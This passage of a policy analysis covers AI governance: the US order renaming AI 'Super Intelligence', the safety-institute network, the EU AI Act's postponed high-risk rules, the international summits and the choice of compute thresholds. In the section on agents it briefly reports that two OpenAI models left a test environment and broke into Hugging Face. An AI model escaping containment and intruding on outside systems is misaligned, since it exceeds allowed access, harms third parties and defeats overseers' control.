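The centre's third name came from a wider change in vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the text and describes the aim as improving the public image of a technology that many Americans distrust. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

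Trump gave a technical justification, writing that current systems far exceed what people imagined when scientists coined the older term and increasingly represent a new era. Yet he defined "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That definition, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, which probably includes spam filters. Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that greatly surpasses human abilities.

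The order therefore changes a name but not the scope of any rule, and it leaves existing regulations, contracts and presidential documents as they were. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order also imposes no duties on private companies and carries no penalties. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* notes that agencies' new terms may cause some confusion, because industry standards, state laws and company compliance programmes still refer to AI.

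Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence that reflects the abilities described in the order. Only Congress can enact it. A definition that covered just the most capable systems could exclude simpler ones, such as software that ranks job applicants, from laws that now cover them. A government could then narrow several AI laws at once by redefining a term they share, without changing the duties they impose.

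### The international network

Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election victory. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists four priorities: research on risks and abilities, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The United States was the network's first chair.

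Members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed the longer name that drops "safety". Britain became coordinator. The members were still Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The UK government's explanation in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* was that the "re-focus reflects long-term priorities and pace of AI development".

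Technical change partly explains why the institutes' network focused on testing methods. Models were changing quickly, and evaluators were struggling to test agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Institutes that use different methods cannot easily compare results, so agreeing on methods was a sensible use of a network with few resources of its own. Testing had also been among its priorities from the start.

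The pace of development explains a change in the network's work much better than it explains the removal of "safety" from its name, since faster progress gives governments more reason to worry about safety. By December 2025, Britain and the United States had removed the word from the names of their institutes, and American officials had orders to resist foreign regulation. Singapore and Canada still have bodies called AI Safety Institutes, so the term had not become technically obsolete. If Trump had lost in 2024 and models had improved just as fast, the network might well have narrowed its work to measurement, but it would probably have kept its name. The political explanation is inferred from timing, since no member has publicly described a deal over the name.

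The new title may also have helped preserve the network by letting American staff keep taking part in a group whose old name their political superiors disliked.

The network has since produced more specific work. In February 2026 it published a list of key practices and open questions about measuring AI. Members then met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guide to best practice. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make two evaluations comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, and what records to keep. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

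The guide builds on a document from the American centre, so the United States was still making substantive contributions. Individual members added papers on questions the network had raised. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, including the software around a model, and Canada's wrote about how much evaluators can disclose without helping attackers. France's advised evaluators with limited time to first identify the decision their results would inform.

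### Telling a new name from a lost function

Whether a renamed body has lost relevance depends partly on whether it still performs its original function and whether anyone acts on its results. An analyst can check the first by comparing the body's current work with its founding plans, task by task, and the second by looking for a decision that the results changed, such as a company fixing a flaw or a minister delaying a release.

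The British institute lost one function in 2025, its work on bias, and kept the rest. Developers use its findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that British testers found. American limits on access threaten both the institute's remaining functions and developers' use of its findings, because it cannot test models it does not have.

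The American centre still tests models, but it has lost much of its role in informing the public. There is little evidence that anyone acts on its work. The administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026. Fall's staff had tested Mythos days before it went offline and had briefed him on its abilities, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision and that it came out of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. The company documents that credit the British institute list no vulnerabilities found by the American one.

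That comparison has weaknesses. Some American testing takes place in classified settings, so a company could fix a flaw without naming the centre. Transformer's article also argues for a stronger centre, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on AI safety. Companies and officials had no legal duty to follow the institute's advice under Biden, so part of its weakness predates both new names. The halt to public assessments is easier to establish, and it happened in June 2026. Dating the loss to the renaming in June 2025 would put it a year too early and leave out the removal of a director and the struggle over who controls testing.

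The test would also miss a body that kept its function and audience while its methods fell behind, for example by evaluating models that answer questions when companies were selling agents that act. The network's members plan to work on agents next, so they appear to recognize this risk.

It is too early to say whether anyone will act on the network's guide. On the day Trump signed the terminology order, he and the leaders of six companies also signed a voluntary agreement. According to Arnold & Porter, the agreement says that an independent outside evaluator or auditor should check each frontier developer's controls. The Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The guide will have reached its intended readers if those evaluators adopt the network's methods.

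## Postponement and loss of support when governments change priorities

Britain's Labour government redirected its AI institute seven months after taking office. The EU has since delayed part of its main AI law under the same Commission president who proposed it. The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 have also moved their summits away from safety.

### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

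The AI Act's longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems. Some of these systems stand alone, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring, policing or border control. Others are built into products such as medical devices and lifts. Developers must check the quality of their data, document how the system works and make sure people can oversee it. For stand-alone systems, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

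The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill published on 19 November 2025, proposed a delay. The Commission argued that many national governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the Act or the bodies that would check some systems before sale. Harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, were also missing. Regulators presume that a company following these standards complies with the law. The Commission warned that starting on time without the standards would raise costs and slow innovation. It presented the bill as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive, and estimated that this bill alone would save €297–433 million.

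The standards were late. According to a timetable published by the Council of the EU, the Commission asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month companies were supposed to start complying. The first, on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as applicable from 14 October.

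The Commission wanted the duties to start a fixed time after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the member states made those latest dates the fixed start dates. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

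| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
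| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and on child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment also changed the content of some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support their learning. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, which is part of the test for whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. They also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules by August 2028.

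Other changes made the Act stricter. The Commission's AI Office gained powers to inspect companies and fine them over systems built on their own general-purpose models. Lawmakers also rejected some of the Commission's cuts. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty to register systems that developers judge not to be high-risk even though they are used in a sensitive field, but Parliament and the member states kept a shorter form of registration.

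### Is postponement ordinary repair?

These changes may not amount to a loss of relevance. Lawmakers postponed the duty but kept most of it, and a duty protects few people if no authority can enforce it. The EU also delayed its new medical device rules by a year in 2020 because of the pandemic, and those rules now apply. The Commission took the same view of the AI Act, calling its amendments "technical in nature" and publishing no impact assessment.

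The missing standards are a weaker reason for moving the deadline than they appear. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and that a company can show compliance in other ways. The Act does legally require an enforcement authority in each member state, and she considers the delays in setting these up the bigger problem. The member states had therefore caused much of the difficulty that they then voted to solve by moving the deadline.

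Late standards also cannot explain the weaker training duty or the narrower definition of a safety component. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by several European organisations, calls the process a vehicle for deregulation and argues that the Commission should have focused on guidance, resources and enforcement. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) criticises the amendment from the other side, arguing that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes while giving Brussels more time.

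The strongest evidence of a real loss is the exemption for products already on sale. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, including copies sold after the deadline. A company that first sells a tool for screening job applications in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. The delay adds 16 months of products to the exempt group. Many will probably lose the exemption because developers update AI products often, but much depends on what regulators count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

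Because of the amendment, a person whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job in 2027 will lack protections that the original law would have provided. The status labels that Gaikwad and colleagues use for AI rules don't capture this change, because the high-risk duties were "enacted but not yet applicable" before the amendment and still are. The AI Act as a whole seems to have kept its relevance, but one part of it was delayed by 16 months and permanently lost its coverage of some products.

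A second delay would greatly weaken the repair argument. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on one, because the new dates no longer depend on the standards. However, lawmakers have already moved one fixed date, and they will have a chance to reconsider the new ones. The Commission plans to adopt a broader "digital fitness check" of EU rules in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*.

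### Did American pressure cause the delay?

In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause in the AI Act, but four months later the Commission proposed one. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) linked the proposal to objections from large technology companies, and noted that the EU had recently weakened some environmental laws after complaints from business and the US government.

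The push to simplify EU law began before Trump won the 2024 election. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, traces it to two reports on Europe's economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to a call from EU leaders in October 2024. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, also asked for a two-year pause. *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), a statement by the employers' federation BusinessEurope, calls the bill "democratic responsiveness" and denies that the Commission was yielding to external pressure. BusinessEurope has an interest in saying so because it got much of what it wanted, but the dates support its claim that the demand was also European.

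American pressure may well have affected how far the Commission went and how quickly. But the duties would probably have started late even without it, because few national authorities were ready. Technical change explains less of the delay. If AI models had stopped improving in 2024, the standards would still have been late and businesses would still have complained about costs. This case is a poor example of the pacing problem, because the institutions fell behind their own timetable.

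### The withdrawn liability directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive as a companion to the AI Act. The Act tries to prevent harm, while the directive would have helped people claim compensation after harm occurred. A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant's fault caused the damage, which is difficult when an AI system's workings are hidden. The directive would have let courts presume the causal link once the claimant had shown the other elements of the case, leaving the defendant to disprove it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

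According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, lawmakers paused work on the proposed directive until they had finished the AI Act. The Commission then updated the text in July 2024. A study for Parliament that September recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, and the legal affairs committee held a hearing on 30 January 2025. Twelve days later, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement".

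The Commission made the announcement in its annual work programme on the same day as Vance's Paris speech against heavy regulation. The speech itself can't have been the cause, because the Commission must have drafted the programme before he spoke. In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision but notes that the directive was already in trouble. EU countries have long struggled to agree on compensation law. In May 2025 Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary.

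Still, nobody had tested whether agreement was possible. National governments had held only preliminary discussions, and the legal affairs committee had planned its vote for January 2026. Kroet (2025) reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that some lawmakers and member states tried to save the text. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the Commission said it would consider a revised proposal or another approach.

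The withdrawn directive counts as a lapse because it never became law, although the Commission ended it deliberately. Europeans can still sue under national law. A revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, will cover products sold from 9 December 2026. Frattone points out that it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. Someone who loses money because a faulty AI system refused them a loan would have to rely on national law, and the withdrawn directive would have helped most with such claims.

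### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits show a loss of support more clearly than the EU's laws do, because a declaration matters only while governments act on it. According to TIME, the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI.

| Summit | Who signed | What the text asked for on safety | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Cooperation on risks from the most capable models, including "catastrophic" harm | An international scientific report |
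| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Shared thresholds for severe risk; separate pledges by 16 companies | Companies published plans; governments agreed no thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, but not the US or Britain | General language about safe and trustworthy AI | Little on safety |
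| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, later 91, including the US, Britain, China and Russia | A call for secure and trustworthy AI | Voluntary initiatives |

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, whose later total was 91 (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*), while the commitments in the texts weakened. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi text, which focuses mostly on spreading AI's benefits. The same US administration refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, so a signature is poor evidence that a government supports AI safety and may only show that the text was easy to accept.

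Trump's election probably explains why the United States refused to sign in Paris, since the Biden administration had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. It explains the British refusal less convincingly. Starmer's government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. If that was the real reason, Britain objected partly because the text was too weak. Critics suspected that ministers wanted to please Washington, which the government denied. The renaming of Britain's institute three days later fits either account, since it also put security first.

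The election does not explain the change in the summit's agenda, because France had decided before Americans voted in 2024 to hold an "Action" summit covering jobs, innovation, culture and AI in the public interest, with safety as part of one theme among several. India then called its own meeting an "Impact" summit. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was the first of the series in the global South, where many governments worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about losing control of it. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes New Delhi as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards". Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi were both already in power at the time of the Bletchley summit. Each host writes much of the agenda, so the summits can change direction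 whenever they move to a new country, even if every government stays in office.

### Promises that outlasted the attention

The scientific report requested at Bletchley has continued to be published. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an interim version for Seoul, a full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The United States backed the first full report but not the second. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the report has had staff and money regardless of what the summits discussed. It may still have lost influence, since the declarations in Paris and New Delhi asked governments to do little about its findings.

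Companies have a mixed record on the commitments they made in Seoul. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each would define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. About ten of the sixteen had published something by the deadline, and more firms have joined since. Bengio's count of 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025 suggests that the practice continued after Paris.

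The Seoul promise to stop has held up less well under competition, and it is the part that would hurt a company's business most. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic went back on its pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready in advance. Both companies still publish frameworks, so a count of documents would miss these changes.

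Publishing a safety framework is no longer entirely voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish one and follow it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks its signatories for something similar. The governments' own main promise in Seoul was to work towards common thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none.

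### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only one of these international instruments designed to bind states. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

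By signing, a government signals only that it intends to join the treaty. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The Council of Europe announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. It counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three members must still ratify. The EU's 27 member states are members, but they have left signing to the EU, so the three will probably have to come from the other 19, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

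In mid-June 2026, more than two years after its adoption, the treaty was still not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU's ratification but no date of entry into force. The Biden administration signed the treaty for the United States on the day it opened for signature, and Trump has taken no step to ratify it. Other governments have kept signing since the change in Washington. Japan and Canada signed on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit, and Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Armenia followed over the next year.

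The treaty has not yet taken legal effect, so it does not count as a loss. But its slow progress helps sceptics of international rules more than any revocation does. Because it does not regulate particular kinds of model, new technology is unlikely to make its text obsolete while ratification is pending. However, it also lets governments choose how to deal with private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the treaty's principles to them directly. A state could ratify on those terms and change little about how companies develop AI.

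## Thresholds and definitions overtaken by new AI systems

New AI systems can't easily make the Council of Europe's treaty obsolete because its drafters named no particular kind of model. Most AI rules are more specific. Legislators have to define the systems their laws cover, and regulators need a number or test that companies can apply before release. New AI systems can make that definition or number outdated even without a change of government or a repeal.

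These cases most strongly support the view that technical change is the main reason AI governance instruments lose relevance. Within about three years, new AI systems and chips overtook the first draft of the EU's AI Act, EU and US compute thresholds, and US limits on chip exports. A new technique can also weaken rules in many countries at once, whereas an election usually changes one government.

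### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems by intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would be high-risk because of the use its developer sold it for. A general-purpose model can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions, so it has no single intended purpose, and the proposal contained no rules for it. The maker of a chatbot would mainly have had to tell users they were talking to a machine.

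The drafters of the EU's AI Act could have anticipated general-purpose systems, since OpenAI had released GPT-3, which already handled many kinds of task, ten months before the Commission proposed the law. Member states began discussing such systems in late 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, they agreed a position that would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to these systems but left the details for later. ChatGPT then made the treatment of general-purpose systems, until then a drafting question, the main dispute over the law. Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on "foundation models". That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023.

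Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reprints the legal definition of a general-purpose model, which covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, however the company sells it.

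That wording is flexible but hard to apply, so the Commission looked for a numerical threshold. Its staff first suggested 10^22 training operations in a 2025 working paper, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares with the final guidelines. Those guidelines, published that July, raised the figure tenfold to 10^23 before any company had to comply with it, and apply it to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as typical of a model with a billion parameters and adds that it is not an absolute rule.

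The repair took a long time. Negotiators agreed on the new rules about 12 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Act entered into force 20 months after the release. The duties for general-purpose models began at 32 months, in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them at 44 months, in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules but kept these duties on schedule. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

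The EU was also lucky that ChatGPT appeared while the law was still a draft, because negotiators could add a chapter. If Parliament and the member states had finished a year earlier, they would have had to amend a law they had just passed.

### How well the Act covers AI agents

An AI agent combines a model with software that lets it use tools. The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system covers systems with varying degrees of autonomy. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* argues that lawmakers designed the Act for rapid progress, because it classifies systems by use and models by capability and impact, without a fixed list of technologies. When the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it can consider the model's autonomy and access to tools. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter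 #112* that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI bots.

The coverage is weaker for companies that build agents on other companies' models. A start-up might connect an existing model to a browser, an email account and a payment service. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The start-up has trained nothing, so it has only the duties that apply to systems. The strictest of those depend on intended purpose, and an agent that does whatever its user asks has no single purpose. ChatGPT exposed a similar gap in the 2021 proposal, but this one concerns systems built on models.

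The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, although a developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The EU's claim to information about an incident during testing may therefore depend on how close the model is to release. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's former lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post.

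The intrusion also happened a few weeks before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission can now demand information and access to models, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, and order a company to withdraw a model, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Those powers cover the models inside most leading agents, but the gap for agent builders remains.

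### Why regulators chose 10^25 and 10^26

Training compute appeals to regulators because a company can calculate it before training begins, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) placed models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations at the frontier, meaning among the most advanced of the time, and models above 10^26 beyond it. Biden's officials set the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order above the frontier, so that the duty to report would begin with the next generation of models.

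EU negotiators wanted to cover the leading models already on sale. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, about twice the EU threshold. The European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing, and estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

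Neither the American nor the EU threshold marks a point at which models become dangerous. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American figure arbitrary and argues that some models below it were already capable enough to be used for harm. The EU threshold did cover those models.

The number of models that reach the EU threshold has grown quickly. Four of the models on Epoch AI's list were public by the end of 2023. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22. The estimates are uncertain because many developers do not disclose their training compute. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores for models whose true figure it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold if its true figure is between about 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25.

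Nobody has published a comparable count for December 2026, so the best guide is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its range runs from about 10 if investment stalls to 80 if it booms. If the central figure is roughly right, the American threshold now covers about as many models as the European one did in early 2025.

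Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 trained with more than 10^26 (45 to 148). They assumed that compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that 30–40% of it would go to training models for release, and that this share would be divided among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Some of the forecast models would not fall under the AI Act, because some companies will not offer their models in Europe.

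### How long a compute threshold stays ahead

If the largest training run now uses C operations, and that figure grows by a factor of g each year, the largest run after t years will use C × g^t. Setting this equal to a threshold T and solving for t gives the crossing time:

t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and that the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, with a range of four to six. A threshold of 10^27 is twice Grok 4's compute, so at fivefold growth the largest run would reach it in ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. The range of growth rates gives four and a half to six months. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the trend would put the first model above 10^27 in about December 2025.

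It is not clear whether that happened on time. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 before June 2027, and noted that developers often keep the exact figures secret. Epoch AI's summary, which includes polling data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Companies may be revealing too little for outsiders to estimate the compute used to train newer models, or training runs may have grown more slowly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that doubts about ever larger runs had spread by February 2025, when many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointing, but argues that the race to scale up is not over.

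The formula can also be checked against past models. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, fivefold annual growth would have taken the largest run past 10^26 in about March 2024. The first known model to cross was Grok-3 in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Growth over the whole period was almost exactly fivefold a year, but it came in one large jump, so the formula's date was 11 months too early. A regulator could use the formula to plan a review, but it is too imprecise to predict a date.

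Growth in training compute may also slow. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months by 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Fivefold annual growth in the largest run would therefore require companies to devote an ever larger share of their chips to a single model.

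By the same arithmetic, raising a threshold tenfold extends its life by ln 10 / ln g years, which is 17 months at fivefold growth and 25 months at threefold. If officials take more than a year to agree on a new number, much of that extension will have passed before the new threshold applies.

### Too many models above the line

Compute thresholds can fail when more models cross them than the drafters intended. The regulator then spreads its staff across models that no longer stand out. This already matters in Brussels, where the unit overseeing systemic-risk models is small, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Lawfare cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

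A higher number would solve this problem, and the Act lets the Commission set one through a delegated act, which changes part of a law without a new legislative process, although Parliament and the member states can block it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" do this when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, it planned to brief member states on an update that September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year. By April, it had still not committed to a change, even though experts and EU governments had asked for one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

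The delay is partly political. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral trained its Large model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and Large 2 with 2.1 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted both. Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to show that a model above it does not pose systemic risk.

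*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That number may already be too low. In December 2023 the threshold was about a fifth of the estimated compute for Google's Gemini Ultra, then the largest known model. Raising it to 10^26 would have restored that ratio in July 2025, when the largest model was Grok 4. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, keeping the same ratio in December 2026 would require a threshold of about 10^27.

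A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so nobody would need to renegotiate the threshold. But companies keep the size of their largest runs secret, so a developer could not tell whether the rule covered its model. A regulator that collects those figures in confidence could publish the resulting threshold each year.

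California's remedy is simpler. Its law on the largest AI developers sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations and requires a state department to recommend every year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

Raising the compute threshold could also exclude models that are still dangerous. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, whereas the compute threshold is fixed. A model as capable as GPT-4 is well behind the frontier in 2026, so it probably no longer meets the Act's definition. But a model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a more capable one. A higher threshold makes sense only if the risk depends on how a model compares with the frontier, or if society has learned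 to cope with the older models.

### When training compute stops tracking capability

Thresholds can also fail because training compute no longer shows how capable a model is, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science when a model uses extra computing to work out an answer. The same trained model can therefore perform at quite different levels depending on how much computing its user pays for.

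The Act's drafters anticipated part of this. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, counts computing toward the threshold if developers use it to improve a model before release, including for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Computing at the time of use doesn't count. The EU threshold had been law for six weeks when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of o1 or its successor o3 from the models' test results, because part of their performance came from computing at the time of use.

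Developers can also copy a stronger model with less compute by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. The new model benefits from the compute used to train the stronger one, but that compute does not count towards its own total. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) identified distillation, more efficient training and reinforcement learning as threats to the threshold in February 2025. A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which came close to o1 on many tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek built it on a model whose training took an estimated 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU threshold.

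Lowering the threshold would catch such models but also many weaker ones, so no single number would separate the capable models from the rest. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 operations, and it considered fewer than half of them notable.

The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do so for ESM3, a model that generates proteins. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. Biden's order would have covered it because the order set a lower limit for biological models.

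Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, citing an internal document, that the Commission had put the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among its lower priorities for 2026. A review of the numerical threshold was on the priority list, although the criteria would do more to address models that are capable for their size.

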